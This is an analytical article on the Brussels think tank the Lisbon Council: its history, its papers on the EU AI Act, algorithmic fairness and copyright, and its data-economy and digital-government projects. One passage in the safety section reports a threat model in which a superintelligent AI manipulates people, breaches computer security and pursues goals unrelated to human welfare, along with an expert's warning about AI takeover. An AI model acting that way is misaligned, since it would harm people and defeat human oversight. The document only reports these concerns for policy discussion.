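# The Lisbon Council and its work on European AI and digital policy

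## The organisation, its people and the EU setting it works in

The Lisbon Council is a think tank in Brussels. It publishes research and policy proposals, and brings officials, company representatives and academics together to discuss them. It works mainly on innovation, the digital economy and European competitiveness, and in the past decade it has added artificial intelligence. It is a Belgian non-profit association (*asbl*) whose full name is The Lisbon Council for Economic Competitiveness and Social Renewal. Paul Hofheinz, Ann Mettler and Tjark de Lange founded it in 2003 and named it after the Lisbon Strategy, a ten-year economic plan that EU leaders had agreed in Lisbon in 2000. It has no connection to Lisbon's city council.

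### The Lisbon Strategy and the founding

The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000), the record of the leaders' meeting of 23 and 24 March, set out the plan's central goal. By 2010 the EU was to become "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world", with more and better jobs and greater social cohesion. The leaders thought average growth of around 3% a year was realistic. They also set many smaller targets, including internet access in every school by the end of 2001. They relied partly on new law but largely on comparing governments' results and holding a review each spring, so a government that fell behind risked little more than embarrassment.

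The founders wanted to add public pressure. Carstens (2003) interviewed them for the weekly newspaper European Voice shortly before the launch. Mettler, a 32-year-old German political scientist, and Hofheinz, a 41-year-old American business journalist, had both worked for the World Economic Forum in Geneva. They moved to Brussels that summer and put their own money into the project. De Lange, a Dutch small-business owner and president of a network of young entrepreneurs, joined soon afterwards. Hofheinz conceded that people tended to laugh at the Lisbon Strategy. Mettler said the group wanted to be "to competitiveness what Greenpeace is to the environment", and added that "we're not a think-tank". She thought enough had already been written about Europe's economic troubles and that the group's job was to translate it for the public.

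According to its *2006 Annual Report* (2006), the Lisbon Council began operating in October 2003 with lectures and a board of economists. In March 2004 Hofheinz and Mettler delivered a "Citizens Manifesto" for faster reform to the EU institutions on the eve of the leaders' spring meeting. Two years later the organisation published its first policy brief, in which Andreas Schleicher of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argued that education was the key to Europe's success. By then the EU's Lisbon strategy was in difficulty. *Last exit to Lisbon* (Pisani-Ferry and Sapir, 2006) recounts that heads of state and government judged its results "mixed" in spring 2005 and narrowed their priorities to growth and employment. The Commission launched a successor strategy, Europe 2020, in 2010, but the Lisbon Council kept its name.

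### From general competitiveness to digital policy

The topic labels in the Lisbon Council's online publications archive show the change of subject. The seven oldest entries, from November 2005 to November 2008, include a study of future jobs written with the consultancy Accenture, an index of human capital in 13 countries and a ranking of university systems. Their only labels are "economy", "innovation", "knowledge society" and "European Union". Of the twelve newest entries, from November 2022 to June 2026, eleven have a label for digital matters, digital government or AI, and the twelfth, on small firms, has "digital" in its title. The labels are the organisation's own, and it may have added the early ones later, but the titles show much the same change.

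Most of the organisation's turn to digital policy came in 2013 and 2014. The Lisbon Council launched its *Plan I(nnovation) for Europe* (2013) with the British innovation foundation Nesta in October 2013, on the eve of a leaders' meeting on innovation and the digital agenda. It was a seven-point plan for growth led by innovation and digital technology. In April 2014, Hofheinz and Mandel (2014) reported in *Bridging the Data Gap* that American consumers and businesses used on average 60% more data per head each month than European ones. They treated heavier use of data as a source of growth and jobs. The Lisbon Council's *2014 Annual Report* (2014) lists further papers on text and data mining and on data-based startups, and records the launch of the European Digital Forum, a joint venture with Nesta for digital entrepreneurs.

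The Lisbon Council also continued to work on general economics. The same annual report covers the Euro Plus Monitor, a ranking of European economies produced with the bank Berenberg, and a briefing on the EU's budget rules by the organisation's chief economist, Alessandro Leipold. Leipold was still writing about the eurozone when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, but by then digital papers made up the larger part of the organisation's output. A brief of May 2017 covered the free movement of data within the EU, and the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter, Vol.15, No.1* (2018) gave AI its own heading, next to digital government and the future of work. Later papers covered the redesign of public services together with their users, then govtech (technology for public services, especially when governments buy it from startups and small firms) in February 2025 and energy data in 2026.

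### Ann Mettler and the European Political Strategy Centre

Mettler left during this change. In 2014, while Jean-Claude Juncker was preparing to take over as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, she and Stian Westlake of Nesta wrote a policy brief on how he should reorganise the Commission. She resigned from all her roles at the Lisbon Council that November. On 1 December Juncker named her head of the European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's new in-house think tank.

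The centre gave the president and the other commissioners policy advice and forward-looking studies. Agence Europe's *Ann Mettler to be new EPSC head* (2014) reported that it would replace an older advisory bureau in January 2015 and work in six teams, including economic, social and foreign affairs. Its head could therefore advise the president directly but was not in charge of any law or budget. In July 2015 Mettler also took over a joint foresight project of the EU institutions. She ran the centre until 2019. The European Commission's *Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action* describes the centre's successor, known as IDEA, as an advisory service that still reports directly to the president.

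Mettler's appointment drew a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates business lobbying. Several technology companies had given money to the Lisbon Council, and the group asked whether the Commission had looked into those ties. The Commission refused to release its assessment, citing Mettler's privacy, but its secretary-general, Catherine Day, explained the safeguards, and Corporate Europe Observatory reproduced her explanation. Mettler had given up her post as vice-chair of a World Economic Forum council on Europe. She would take no part in tenders linked to the Lisbon Council, and the centre would publish the agendas, speakers and outcomes of its events with outside groups. Day saw no reason to bar particular organisations from contact with the centre.

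In *Appointment of head of Commission's 'think-tank' highlights inadequate conflict of interest assessment* (2015), Corporate Europe Observatory still objected, mainly to the form that new officials fill in. The form asks whether, in the candidate's own opinion, a personal interest might impair their independence, "in particular a family or financial interest". It does not ask about earlier employers, funders or professional networks. The criticism of the procedure is fair, since the ban on tenders did not cover advice, which the centre existed to give. But the group did not report any decision in which Mettler favoured her old organisation or its donors. LobbyFacts' *The Lisbon Council for Economic Competitiveness and Social Renewal asbl* lists 20 meetings between the Lisbon Council and senior Commission figures from December 2014 to August 2023, none of them with her or the centre. The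 Commission did not publish meetings with lower-level staff in those years, so such contact would not appear.

Mettler later moved into energy policy. From 2020 to 2025 she was vice-president for Europe at Breakthrough Energy, which Bill Gates founded to speed up the move to clean energy. According to *CV Ann Mettler*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, she is now president of Catalyse Europe, a new organisation for energy security and clean technology, and a board member of the European Innovation Council, which funds new technology for the EU. She also spoke at a Lisbon Council lunch on European competitiveness in the second half of 2025.

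### The change of leadership in 2025 and the present organisation

Hofheinz had been president for more than twenty years when he died in 2025. His partners' tributes suggest that much of the network was his own. The Progressive Policy Institute, the Washington think tank that published the 2014 data brief with him, spoke of 15 years of collaboration. In *Rest in peace, Paul* (2025), the consultancy Public Digital recalled joint meetings with European leaders at the Commission's headquarters.

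To fill the gap, the board announced in May, in the Lisbon Council's *New Leadership, Same Values* (2025), that David Osimo, the director of research, would become executive director, in charge of strategy, research and finances. De Lange, who was already treasurer, also became president and leads the board. Mettler publicly endorsed both choices. Osimo has worked on technology, innovation and science for more than 25 years, and had co-written the organisation's ten-step plan for designing public services with the people who use them. Later that year, Katarzyna Szkuta joined as director of strategy to lead the policy work in Brussels.

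The Lisbon Council has more than 30 researchers in over 25 research consortia, according to its *Newsletter Vol. 22 No.2* (2025). Its staff page lists 48 people, but that overstates the payroll because it includes Hofheinz as co-founder, members of the governing bodies and seven senior fellows, some of whom have their main jobs elsewhere. Fourteen people on the page have "project" in their job titles and three are policy analysts. A governing board and a general assembly oversee the work.

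The organisation's funding helps explain the number of project managers. Roughly two-thirds of its activities in 2024–2025 depended on projects supported by the Commission and Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Horizon Europe mostly funds work that groups of universities, companies, public bodies and non-profits from several countries propose together in open competitions. A think tank in such a group typically writes the policy recommendations, runs surveys or organises events. This work is steadier than writing policy briefs but gives the think tank less freedom, because it has to deliver what the grant agreement lists.

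### The AI Act and the making of EU law

Much of the Lisbon Council's recent writing on AI concerns the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. It bans a few uses outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, on conditions that include risk management, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mainly requires that people know what they are dealing with, and it leaves most other software alone. Separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025, cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document these models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. For the most capable models,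 they must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new start of the high-risk duties in 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026, and in 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026), the core transparency duties kept their date of 2 August 2026. The amendment also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, one covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that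 generate material depicting child sexual abuse.

The same amendment shows where an outside organisation can make its case. The Commission proposes EU laws; the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which national ministers sit, amend and adopt them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the Parliament's research service, the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, the Council and the Parliament settled their positions in March 2026, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June. A think tank has no vote, but it can answer the Commission's consultations before and after a proposal, send amendments to members of the Parliament, or publish a paper while the text can still be changed. It can also sit on an advisory group, as Mettler once did for the Lisbon Council, or ask for a meeting. Seven of the 20 meetings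 on the LobbyFacts list were with Andrus Ansip, the commissioner for the digital single market from 2014 to 2019, or with his staff. The list is evidence of access but weak evidence of influence, because many other groups were pressing for the same things.

Organisations that do this kind of work declare their aims, staff and funding in the EU Transparency Register, a public database. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* counted 17,269 entries, 47% of them from companies and business associations. Registrants write their own entries and choose their category, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Thinking allowed?* (2016) criticised the definition of a think tank as very vague. The Lisbon Council has been in the register since October 2008. For 2023 it declared 30 people, equal to 25 full-time posts, and stated that it does not represent commercial interests. It gave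 no figure for lobbying costs, which organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to report since September 2021.

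## What its papers on artificial intelligence argue

The Lisbon Council makes its main arguments about AI in five papers from 2018 to 2026. The papers differ on some points, and the earliest includes a note that its opinions are the author's alone. The two papers from 2018 predate ChatGPT and the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, so they now matter mainly as a record of what the organisation's leaders thought at the time.

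### Hofheinz on bias, 2018

Many critics feared that AI would copy human prejudice. Hofheinz (2018), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argued nearly the opposite. An algorithm pursues the goal that people set for it, so people can set it the goal of treating groups fairly. One of his examples was image search. Left alone, a search for pictures of physicists returns mostly white men, but engineers can adjust the system so that Marie Curie and other women appear more often. He made seven proposals:

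1. Governments should lead on AI, and civil society should work on solutions as well as raise concerns.
2. Regulators should not try to pry open the "black boxes" of algorithms, since often even the programmers do not know how a system reached its conclusion.
3. Organisations that use algorithms should monitor the results constantly, much as companies keep accounts.
4. Legal liability should rest with the owners and operators of the machines.
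5. The public and policymakers should know which outcomes a system pursues.
6. Technical bodies should develop standards and codes of conduct, such as the standard for ethical design then in preparation at the engineers' association IEEE.
7. Social media platforms should confirm the identity of people who post, particularly those who place political advertising.

Hofheinz's main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. He describes a rule called demographic parity, under which the bank approves an equal proportion of applicants from each group. He then offers "equal opportunity" as a solution, but explains it as one group receiving as many loans as another, which is demographic parity again. His source, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), defines equal opportunity as giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan whichever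 group they belong to.

The difference determines who gets a loan. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank, that 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay, and that the bank can tell exactly which applicants would do so.

| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Good borrowers refused | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
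| Split the same 90 loans equally | 45 | 45 | 15, all in A | 15, all in B |
| Lend equally and refuse no good borrower | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30, all in B |

Lending to everyone who would repay, and no one else, satisfies equal opportunity because every good borrower gets a loan. Splitting the 90 loans equally between the groups satisfies demographic parity, but then a good borrower has a 75% chance of a loan in A and a 100% chance in B. The bank can satisfy both rules by making 60 loans to each group, but 30 of those loans will default.

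Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity "seriously flawed" because it would let a bank choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of applicants from each. Such uneven selection can easily happen when the bank has few records on one group. Hofheinz nevertheless cites them as showing that one formula can serve both successful lending and balance between groups.

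Some common ideas of fairness conflict whenever groups repay at different rates. Let T be the share of good borrowers who get a loan, and F the share of future defaulters who get one. Hardt and colleagues use the term "equalized odds" for a rule that gives each group the same T and the same F. Such a rule approves 0.6T + 0.4F of the applicants in A and 0.3T + 0.7F of those in B. The gap is 0.3(T − F), which is zero only when T equals F, and then the bank is lending without regard to who will repay. No useful lending rule can therefore meet both equalized odds and demographic parity.

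Equalized odds also conflicts with the idea that approved borrowers should be equally likely to repay in each group. If T is 80% and F is 20%, the bank makes 56 loans in A, and 48 of those borrowers (86%) repay. It makes 38 loans in B, and 24 (63%) repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. A score is calibrated if, among people whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying, 70% do repay. Hardt and colleagues report the result as showing that a score calibrated within each group does not in general satisfy equalized odds. The exceptions are when the groups have equal repayment rates or the bank predicts perfectly.

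None of this refutes Hofheinz's main point. The bank's choice of goal does decide who gets a loan, and he wanted society to define fairness before writing it into law. But equal opportunity takes repayment rates as given, so it cannot correct for past treatment that left one group less able to repay. Hofheinz also wrote that most algorithms' results depend more on their goals than on their data. That claim is weak, because a bank with few records on a group will misjudge its members whatever goal it sets.

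### Ilves on safety, 2018

Luukas Ilves, then the Lisbon Council's deputy director, took the problem of data more seriously in *Responsible, Safe and Secure AI* (2018), a briefing note for the Tallinn Digital Summit that October. He began with ways AI fails. Google's advertising system had shown advertisements for highly paid jobs to men more often than to women, probably because it had learned that men clicked on them more. Changes to an image too small for people to see could make a system mistake a sports car for a toaster. People could also rely so heavily on automation that they were unprepared when it failed, as he thought had happened in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

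Ilves set out five areas of work. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups should collaborate, including with China. They should avoid holding back development. They should promote awareness and transparency through testing, labels and standards. They should make clear which people are responsible when a system causes harm. They should also invest in safe and robust AI. Ilves wanted public money for this investment because competing companies might spend too little on something that benefits everyone. His research topics included realistic testing, tools that explain decisions, protection against tampering with data, and kill switches.

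Ilves based his case against bans mainly on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can find the plants that make nuclear or chemical weapons, but a weapon's autonomy lies in code that its owner can hide or change, and anyone can attach a gun to a civilian drone. A ban would therefore restrain only those with scruples. He preferred to discuss limits on where armies use such weapons and rules on which decisions need a human. He extended the argument to other products and to research, where it is weaker. A company that sells software openly cannot hide it as an army can, and the EU later banned some civilian uses of AI.

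One short section deals with the fear that AI could threaten humanity. Ilves described how a machine more intelligent than people might manipulate them, breach their computer security and pursue goals unrelated to human welfare. He wrote that most AI researchers dismissed this as science fiction, but that even sceptics agreed nobody could rule it out. He thought such scenarios were useful, even if sensational, because they drew attention to society's dependence on automated systems. Experts still disagree in 2026, but some leading researchers now describe the danger as close. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke in November of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

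The two men differed most clearly on explanation. Hofheinz called the opening of black boxes "a fool's errand". Ilves called explainability "a must", at least after the event, so that investigators could establish what had happened and why. Hofheinz's view was hard to reconcile with his own demand that a bank give a "full explanation" when it refuses a loan. A bank that cannot see why its system marked an applicant down can describe the system's goal and overall record, but not the reason for that refusal. The AI Act took a position between the two. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision that relied on most kinds of high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not give them access to the model itself.

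### AI and workers, 2022

By 2022 the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, and the Lisbon Council addressed the text directly. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can Do for Workers* (2022), Jhonatan Ewunetie and Hofheinz argued that AI could ease Europe's shortage of skilled workers. The organisation's website lists the date as February on the paper's page and December in the publications archive. December must be right, because the paper cites a talk from October 2022.

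Ewunetie and Hofheinz argue that employers rely too heavily on degrees, although people acquire an estimated 70% of workplace knowledge on the job. Software can search a company's records for skills that no certificate shows, then match people to vacancies or training. One of their examples, a product from Workday, reduced a database of 200 million skills to 55,000 standard ones. Workday, a personnel software company, supported the research. Ewunetie and Hofheinz report that many companies use such tools, but they give no measurements of whether hiring became fairer or better.

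The Lisbon Council's papers on artificial intelligence include six recommendations for the AI Act. Lawmakers should avoid duplicating existing rules, notably the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. They should also adopt the OECD's definition of AI, keep the list of high-risk uses short, avoid requiring outside checks before sale, write flexible requirements, and align standards internationally.

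The most contested question was whether independent firms should have to certify AI systems before they could be sold, as some members of the European Parliament wanted. Ewunetie and Hofheinz replied that this would slow companies down, raise costs and expose trade secrets, and that self-assessment had worked well for other products for 14 years. They offered no evidence that it had worked well, and a company that assesses itself has a reason to be lenient. The final Act treats recruitment software as high-risk but lets its developers check their own compliance. This is weak evidence that the paper had any influence, because the Commission's original proposal already relied on self-assessment.

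Their claim that existing law already protected workers is less convincing. They cited Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Yet they also wrote that most workplace tools only advise a human, and on a plain reading the article does not cover those tools. They also relied on the market, concluding that methods such as facial analysis of video interviews were in retreat because the American company HireVue had withdrawn its version after criticism. Lawmakers still banned emotion recognition at work in the AI Act, except for medical or safety reasons.

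Ewunetie and Hofheinz also expected that AI would not replace people on a large scale, citing a study of the American labour market from 1850 to 2015. That history is now a weaker guide. Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026) point out in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* that generative AI, unlike earlier waves of automation, is useful for cognitive, non-routine tasks.

The 2022 paper is the closest of the five to an institutional position on the AI Act. It offers "six recommendations for policymakers", and Hofheinz discussed it at a roundtable that December with Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the law. The twelve newest entries in the publications archive, up to June 2026, include no formal submission on the Act or its 2026 amendment, though a response to a Commission consultation could be on the Commission's website instead. Without such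 a document, one can only infer the organisation's position from its papers.

### Copyright and training outside the EU, 2025

In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025), João Pedro Quintais examined a single line in the AI Act's preamble and asked whether the Act's copyright duties cover models trained outside the EU. Quintais teaches law at the University of Amsterdam and is a Lisbon Council senior fellow.

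EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. Scholars disagree about whether this covers all AI training, but lawmakers wrote the AI Act on the assumption that developers would rely on it. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy that covers these opt-outs. According to Recital 106, in the preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. Lawmakers wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under looser rules elsewhere.

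Quintais objects that copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where copying happens governs that copying. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, a company copies works and trains a model in Japan, where the rules on data mining are looser, then offers the model in the EU. A European author sues because the company ignored an opt-out. Even if a European court accepted the case, it would apply Japanese law to the training, and the author would probably lose. Quintais argues that the recital cannot change that because recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. *All AIs on the EU* (2025), a law article, also notes that Article 53 does not mention the reach set out in the recital.

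Other lawyers disagree with him, and he answers three of their arguments:

- Some treat respect for opt-outs as a condition of entering the EU market, like a safety standard for imported goods. Quintais replies that Article 53 requires compliance only with EU copyright law, which does not reach copying abroad.
- A compromise would apply the duty only when a developer copies from websites on servers in the EU. He thinks this impractical, because many websites keep copies on servers around the world and the EU's Court of Justice insists on an identifiable place.
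- Others see training and sale in the EU as parts of one process. He replies that copyright law treats copying works and offering a finished model as separate acts.

Quintais's case is strong on copyright infringement but weaker on the AI Act's own penalties, which do not depend on infringement and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He writes that violating Recital 106 would breach the Act and lead to administrative penalties, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a recital cannot create duties.

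His reading would also give companies a reason to train abroad, which the recital was meant to prevent. He doubts that rights holders would gain much from the wider rule, and MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that he suggested legislators remove the recital. He also warns companies, however, that they would struggle to do all their copying outside the EU, and that foreign law can be riskier, as the American lawsuits over fair use show. Meta and Google, which supported the project, would benefit from his interpretation. But Quintais (2024) had already written about the question under the same title on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, seven months before the brief.

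### AI in science, 2026

In *Making European Science Flourish in the AI Age* (2026), Jonathan Wareham of the Esade business school in Barcelona turns from the limits on AI companies to the needs of researchers. He treats AlphaFold as the example to follow. This DeepMind system predicts the shapes of proteins and learned from decades of publicly funded measurements. A language model can learn from untidy text, but scientific AI needs data from expensive instruments and strict procedures, in a form that other laboratories can compare. Wareham therefore sees public research as an advantage that Europe should build on instead of copying other regions.

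AlphaFold supports Wareham's point about public data better than his point about Europe. He credits the European Bioinformatics Institute with curating the protein database, but the Protein Data Bank began in the United States, and the institute is one of several partners that run it.

Wareham identifies two main shortages, computing power and usable data. In June 2025 the EU had 4.8% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, and the United States had 74.5%. Only 30–40% of the EU's scientific datasets fully meet the "FAIR" principles, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. He attributes that estimate to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but his footnote cites a 2018 study by the Commission's research department and the consultancy PwC, so the figure may be well out of date.

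The EU's answer to scattered data is 14 "common European data spaces", shared systems for sectors such as health, energy and agriculture. Wareham supports them but lists serious obstacles. Companies fear for their trade secrets, countries apply different privacy rules, and makers of farm machinery such as John Deere keep data in their own formats. He wants EU bodies to set minimum standards for publicly funded datasets. He also wants an EU-wide system for allocating computing time and accreditation for the specialists who look after data. RAISE, the EU's new virtual institute for AI in science, would align practice across the data spaces.

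He also wants the Data Spaces Support Centre, now an advisory body, to issue binding legal interpretations. That would be difficult because the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret EU law, so a company that followed the centre's interpretation could still lose in court.

Wareham's proposal that data rules should accommodate companies' needs, and in many cases "prioritise" them, is the most debatable. His brief, which builds on discussions held with Google DeepMind, argues that companies hold some of the best scientific data and will not share it if that means revealing their secrets. The EU's science advisers put more weight on the risk of depending on companies. *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* warns that a few companies, largely American and Chinese, own most AI infrastructure, that public laboratories depend on them for computing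 power, and that commercial secrecy makes results hard to reproduce. It proposes a European institute with its own computing power and a council to fund researchers.

CFG, a Brussels think tank, wants RAISE to prioritise helping to close a gap in safety research. It estimates that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety, compared with 50–90% in other industries. Wareham does not give RAISE this task, although Ilves had asked for public funding for safety research in 2018.

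## Its data economy study and digital government projects

The Lisbon Council has long argued that Europe should make more use of data, and for several years it helped estimate the value of that use. It did this through the European Data Market Study, a series of reports for the European Commission on the people and companies that work with data in the EU and the wider effects of their work. Its partner, the market research firm IDC, did most of the calculations.

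### Who did what

The Commission ordered the first study in 2013 and an update for 2017 to 2020, according to its text in The Living Library's *The European data market*. *Second Interim Report* (Micheletti and Pepato, 2019), from the second round, names both the Lisbon Council and IDC's Italian company on its cover, but both authors worked for IDC. *Second Report on Facts and Figures* (Glennon, Kolding and colleagues, 2023), from the third round of 2021 to 2023, had seven authors from IDC and two from the Lisbon Council, Cristina Moise and David Osimo. IDC analysts ran the models behind the indicators, so the figures are more fairly credited to IDC than to the Lisbon Council. The Lisbon Council also describes eight studies of particular subjects, such as healthcare and AI, and webinars at which outside experts discussed the results.

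The Lisbon Council probably has no formal part in the current round, for 2024 to 2026. The award notice, the European Commission's *European Data Market Study 2024-2026* (2024), lists IDC Italia as the only contractor, at a price of €469,900, and names no subcontractors. The notice is not conclusive, because two people from another firm, CARSA, wrote one of the round's reports, *Story on the Common European Mobility Data Space* (Graziadio and Weström, 2025), but that report doesn't list the Lisbon Council as an author either. The contract dates from December 2023 and should end in February 2027, since the tender, the European Commission's *European Data Market Study 2024-2026* (2023), set its length at 38 months.

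### What the indicators count

Glennon and colleagues define the main indicators as follows:

- Data professionals are workers for whom collecting, managing, analysing or presenting data is the main part, or a relevant part, of the job.
- Data companies are either suppliers, whose main business is data products and services, or users, which analyse data intensively to improve some other business.
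- The data market is the value of the data products and services that customers in the EU buy. It includes imports and leaves out exports.
- The data economy is the total effect of that market on the economy, including effects on people and companies that buy no data products themselves.

The first of these categories has changed since the 2013 study, which counted "data workers" under a slightly narrower definition. The third round excluded a newly described group, "data consumers", who rely on data for their decisions but work directly with it only part of the time. An analyst who prepares sales charts therefore counts as a data professional, but the manager who acts on them does not.

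Journalists have confused the indicators with one another. Markeviciute (2026), in *€500 billion-worth European data economy troubles continue*, put the data market at more than €115 billion in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *European data economy continues upward trend despite GDPR concerns* (2026) gave the same figure for the data economy and €500 billion for the "broader" data economy. The Spanish regional government of Castilla-La Mancha summarised the latest round in *Análisis del Informe sobre el Mercado Europeo de Datos 2024-2026* (2026). It lists €115 billion as the revenues of data suppliers, including exports, and puts the data market at €100 billion and the data economy at €631 billion.

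### How €73 billion becomes €495 billion

In 2022 the EU's data market was worth €73 billion and its data economy €495 billion. Glennon and colleagues get from the first figure to the second by adding up four effects:

1. The direct effect is the value of the data market itself, €73 billion.
2. The backward indirect effect is the increase in data suppliers' revenues.
3. The forward indirect effect is the gain to companies that use data, such as a retailer that adjusts its prices in real time. IDC groups industries by whether it expects a high, medium or low effect, and uses multipliers to estimate the gains.
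4. The induced effect is the extra spending by workers whom all these companies hire or pay more. IDC estimates this with multipliers too.

The last three effects together come to €422 billion, or 85% of the total. In the central forecast scenario for 2030, the data economy reaches €837 billion, including €116 billion from the data market. Induced effects make up nearly 36%, or about €300 billion, which leaves roughly €420 billion for the two indirect effects. This split is approximate because the 36% appears to cover the UK as well as the EU.

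Most of the total therefore depends on multipliers, the least certain part of the study. IDC bases them on research by consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte, its own survey of businesses, and assumptions about how quickly companies adopt new tools. Glennon and colleagues call the forward indirect effect the most difficult to estimate and use substitute indicators where data are missing. If the three added effects were 10% too high, the total would fall by €42 billion, more than half the size of the data market.

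The other indicators rely more directly on observed data, though they also involve modelling. IDC's figures for technology spending are estimates that it sells commercially. For the shortage of data professionals, the team combined international labour statistics, Eurostat's figures on student enrolment and searches of job sites such as LinkedIn, then modelled how many people would enter and leave the profession. The IDC analysts who built the models also check one another's results, which can catch arithmetic mistakes but not an assumption they all share.

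The estimates are hard to compare over time because the study's methods changed. TechCentral.ie puts the data economy at €325 billion for 2019, and Glennon and colleagues put it at €434 billion for 2020. That would be a rise of a third in the first year of the pandemic, but much of it probably comes from IDC's 2021 revision of the model. The revised model counted suppliers in many more industries, and the estimate of indirect effects rose significantly.

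The comparison with GDP is also loose. Glennon and colleagues put the data economy at 3.9% of EU GDP in 2022, but GDP counts only the value that each company adds, while a supplier's revenue also covers what it pays other companies. The percentage implies a GDP of about €12.7 trillion, but the EU's GDP that year was close to €16 trillion at current prices. The total is too narrow in one respect, since it leaves out benefits such as better health and cleaner air unless they increase business activity.

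### The latest figures and forecasts

The current round has estimates up to 2024, when the data economy was worth about €580 billion, and forecasts for 2025 and 2030. The table gives the forecasts for the 27 EU countries, as Castilla-La Mancha reports them.

| Indicator | 2025 | 2030, challenge | 2030, baseline | 2030, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data professionals | 8.6 million | 9.9 million | 10.2 million | 11.5 million |
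| Data suppliers | 280,000 | 314,000 | 333,000 | 351,000 |
| Data users (companies) | 674,000 | 806,000 | 953,000 | 1.16 million |
| Suppliers' revenues | €115bn | €143bn | €149bn | €173bn |
| Data market | €100bn | €121bn | €126bn | €142bn |
| Data economy | €631bn | €743bn | €815bn | €908bn |
| Shortage of data professionals | 535,000 | 757,000 | 631,000 | 839,000 |

The baseline assumes moderate growth, high interest rates and long wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. In the high-growth scenario, international tensions ease and investment in digital technology rises. In the challenge scenario, conflicts disrupt the supply of semiconductors, and governments put defence and industry ahead of digital spending. The shortage of data professionals is worse in both of these scenarios than in the baseline. Rapid growth raises demand faster than schools and employers can train people. Glennon and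 colleagues explained in the previous round that in a weak economy, graduates choose other careers and fewer people retrain.

IDC's best case is less optimistic than it was in the 2022 measurements, when the high-growth scenario put the data economy above €1 trillion by 2030. No scenario now reaches that figure. IDC's forecast of the 2025 data market has changed little, from €98 billion to €100 billion. Both numbers come from its own models, so the small change shows that its estimates are consistent but doesn't confirm that they are accurate.

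The current round has two new indicators. One is the volume of data that flows to and between the main cloud facilities in EU countries. In the baseline scenario, this volume grows more than eightfold from 2025 to 2030, while the value of the data economy grows by 29%, so growth in volume is a poor guide to growth in value. The other is data maturity, which combines companies' use of AI, cloud services and similar tools. Denmark scores 4.0 and Sweden 3.9, compared with 2.6 for Germany and 1.4 for Italy.

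The Commission says in its notices for the current round that it has used the indicators to define data policies. It also uses them to monitor the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital goals for 2030. In *The European Data Market study 2024-2026* (2024), the Commission credits the monitoring tool with "significantly influencing European policy strategies", but does not name any law or decision that the tool changed.

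The figures are useful for following the market as long as the method stays the same from year to year, but they cannot show which policy caused the growth. Each scenario changes interest rates, wars, regulation and investment together, so the €165 billion gap between the lowest and highest forecasts for 2030 does not estimate the value of better data policy.

### Public services and the govtech market

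The Lisbon Council's work on digital government deals with individual services. UserCentriCities, a consortium of 28 members, compares how cities design digital services around the people who use them. Its 2023 report covers 21 cities and combines adoption figures with examples of good practice. According to the Lisbon Council, Rotterdam, for instance, employs 25 service designers and has a user interface laboratory, while Bratislava reviews and improves its online property tax payment every year. A November 2022 paper from the project dealt with "proactive" services, which an authority offers without waiting for people to apply.

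Other cities can copy these examples, but they describe a city's work more than its benefits to residents. To show that its designers improve services, Rotterdam would need results from before and after a change, such as the share of people who complete an application without help. The 21 cities are also unlikely to be typical, since the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 20 No. 1* (2023) calls them "leading European cities".

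Govtech4All, a second consortium, helps public administrations work with startups. Its 21 partners endorsed their agreement on stage in Brussels in 2023, using the electronic signature in Diia, the Ukrainian government's app for public services. Ukraine had recently joined, after Hofheinz travelled to Kyiv to invite it.

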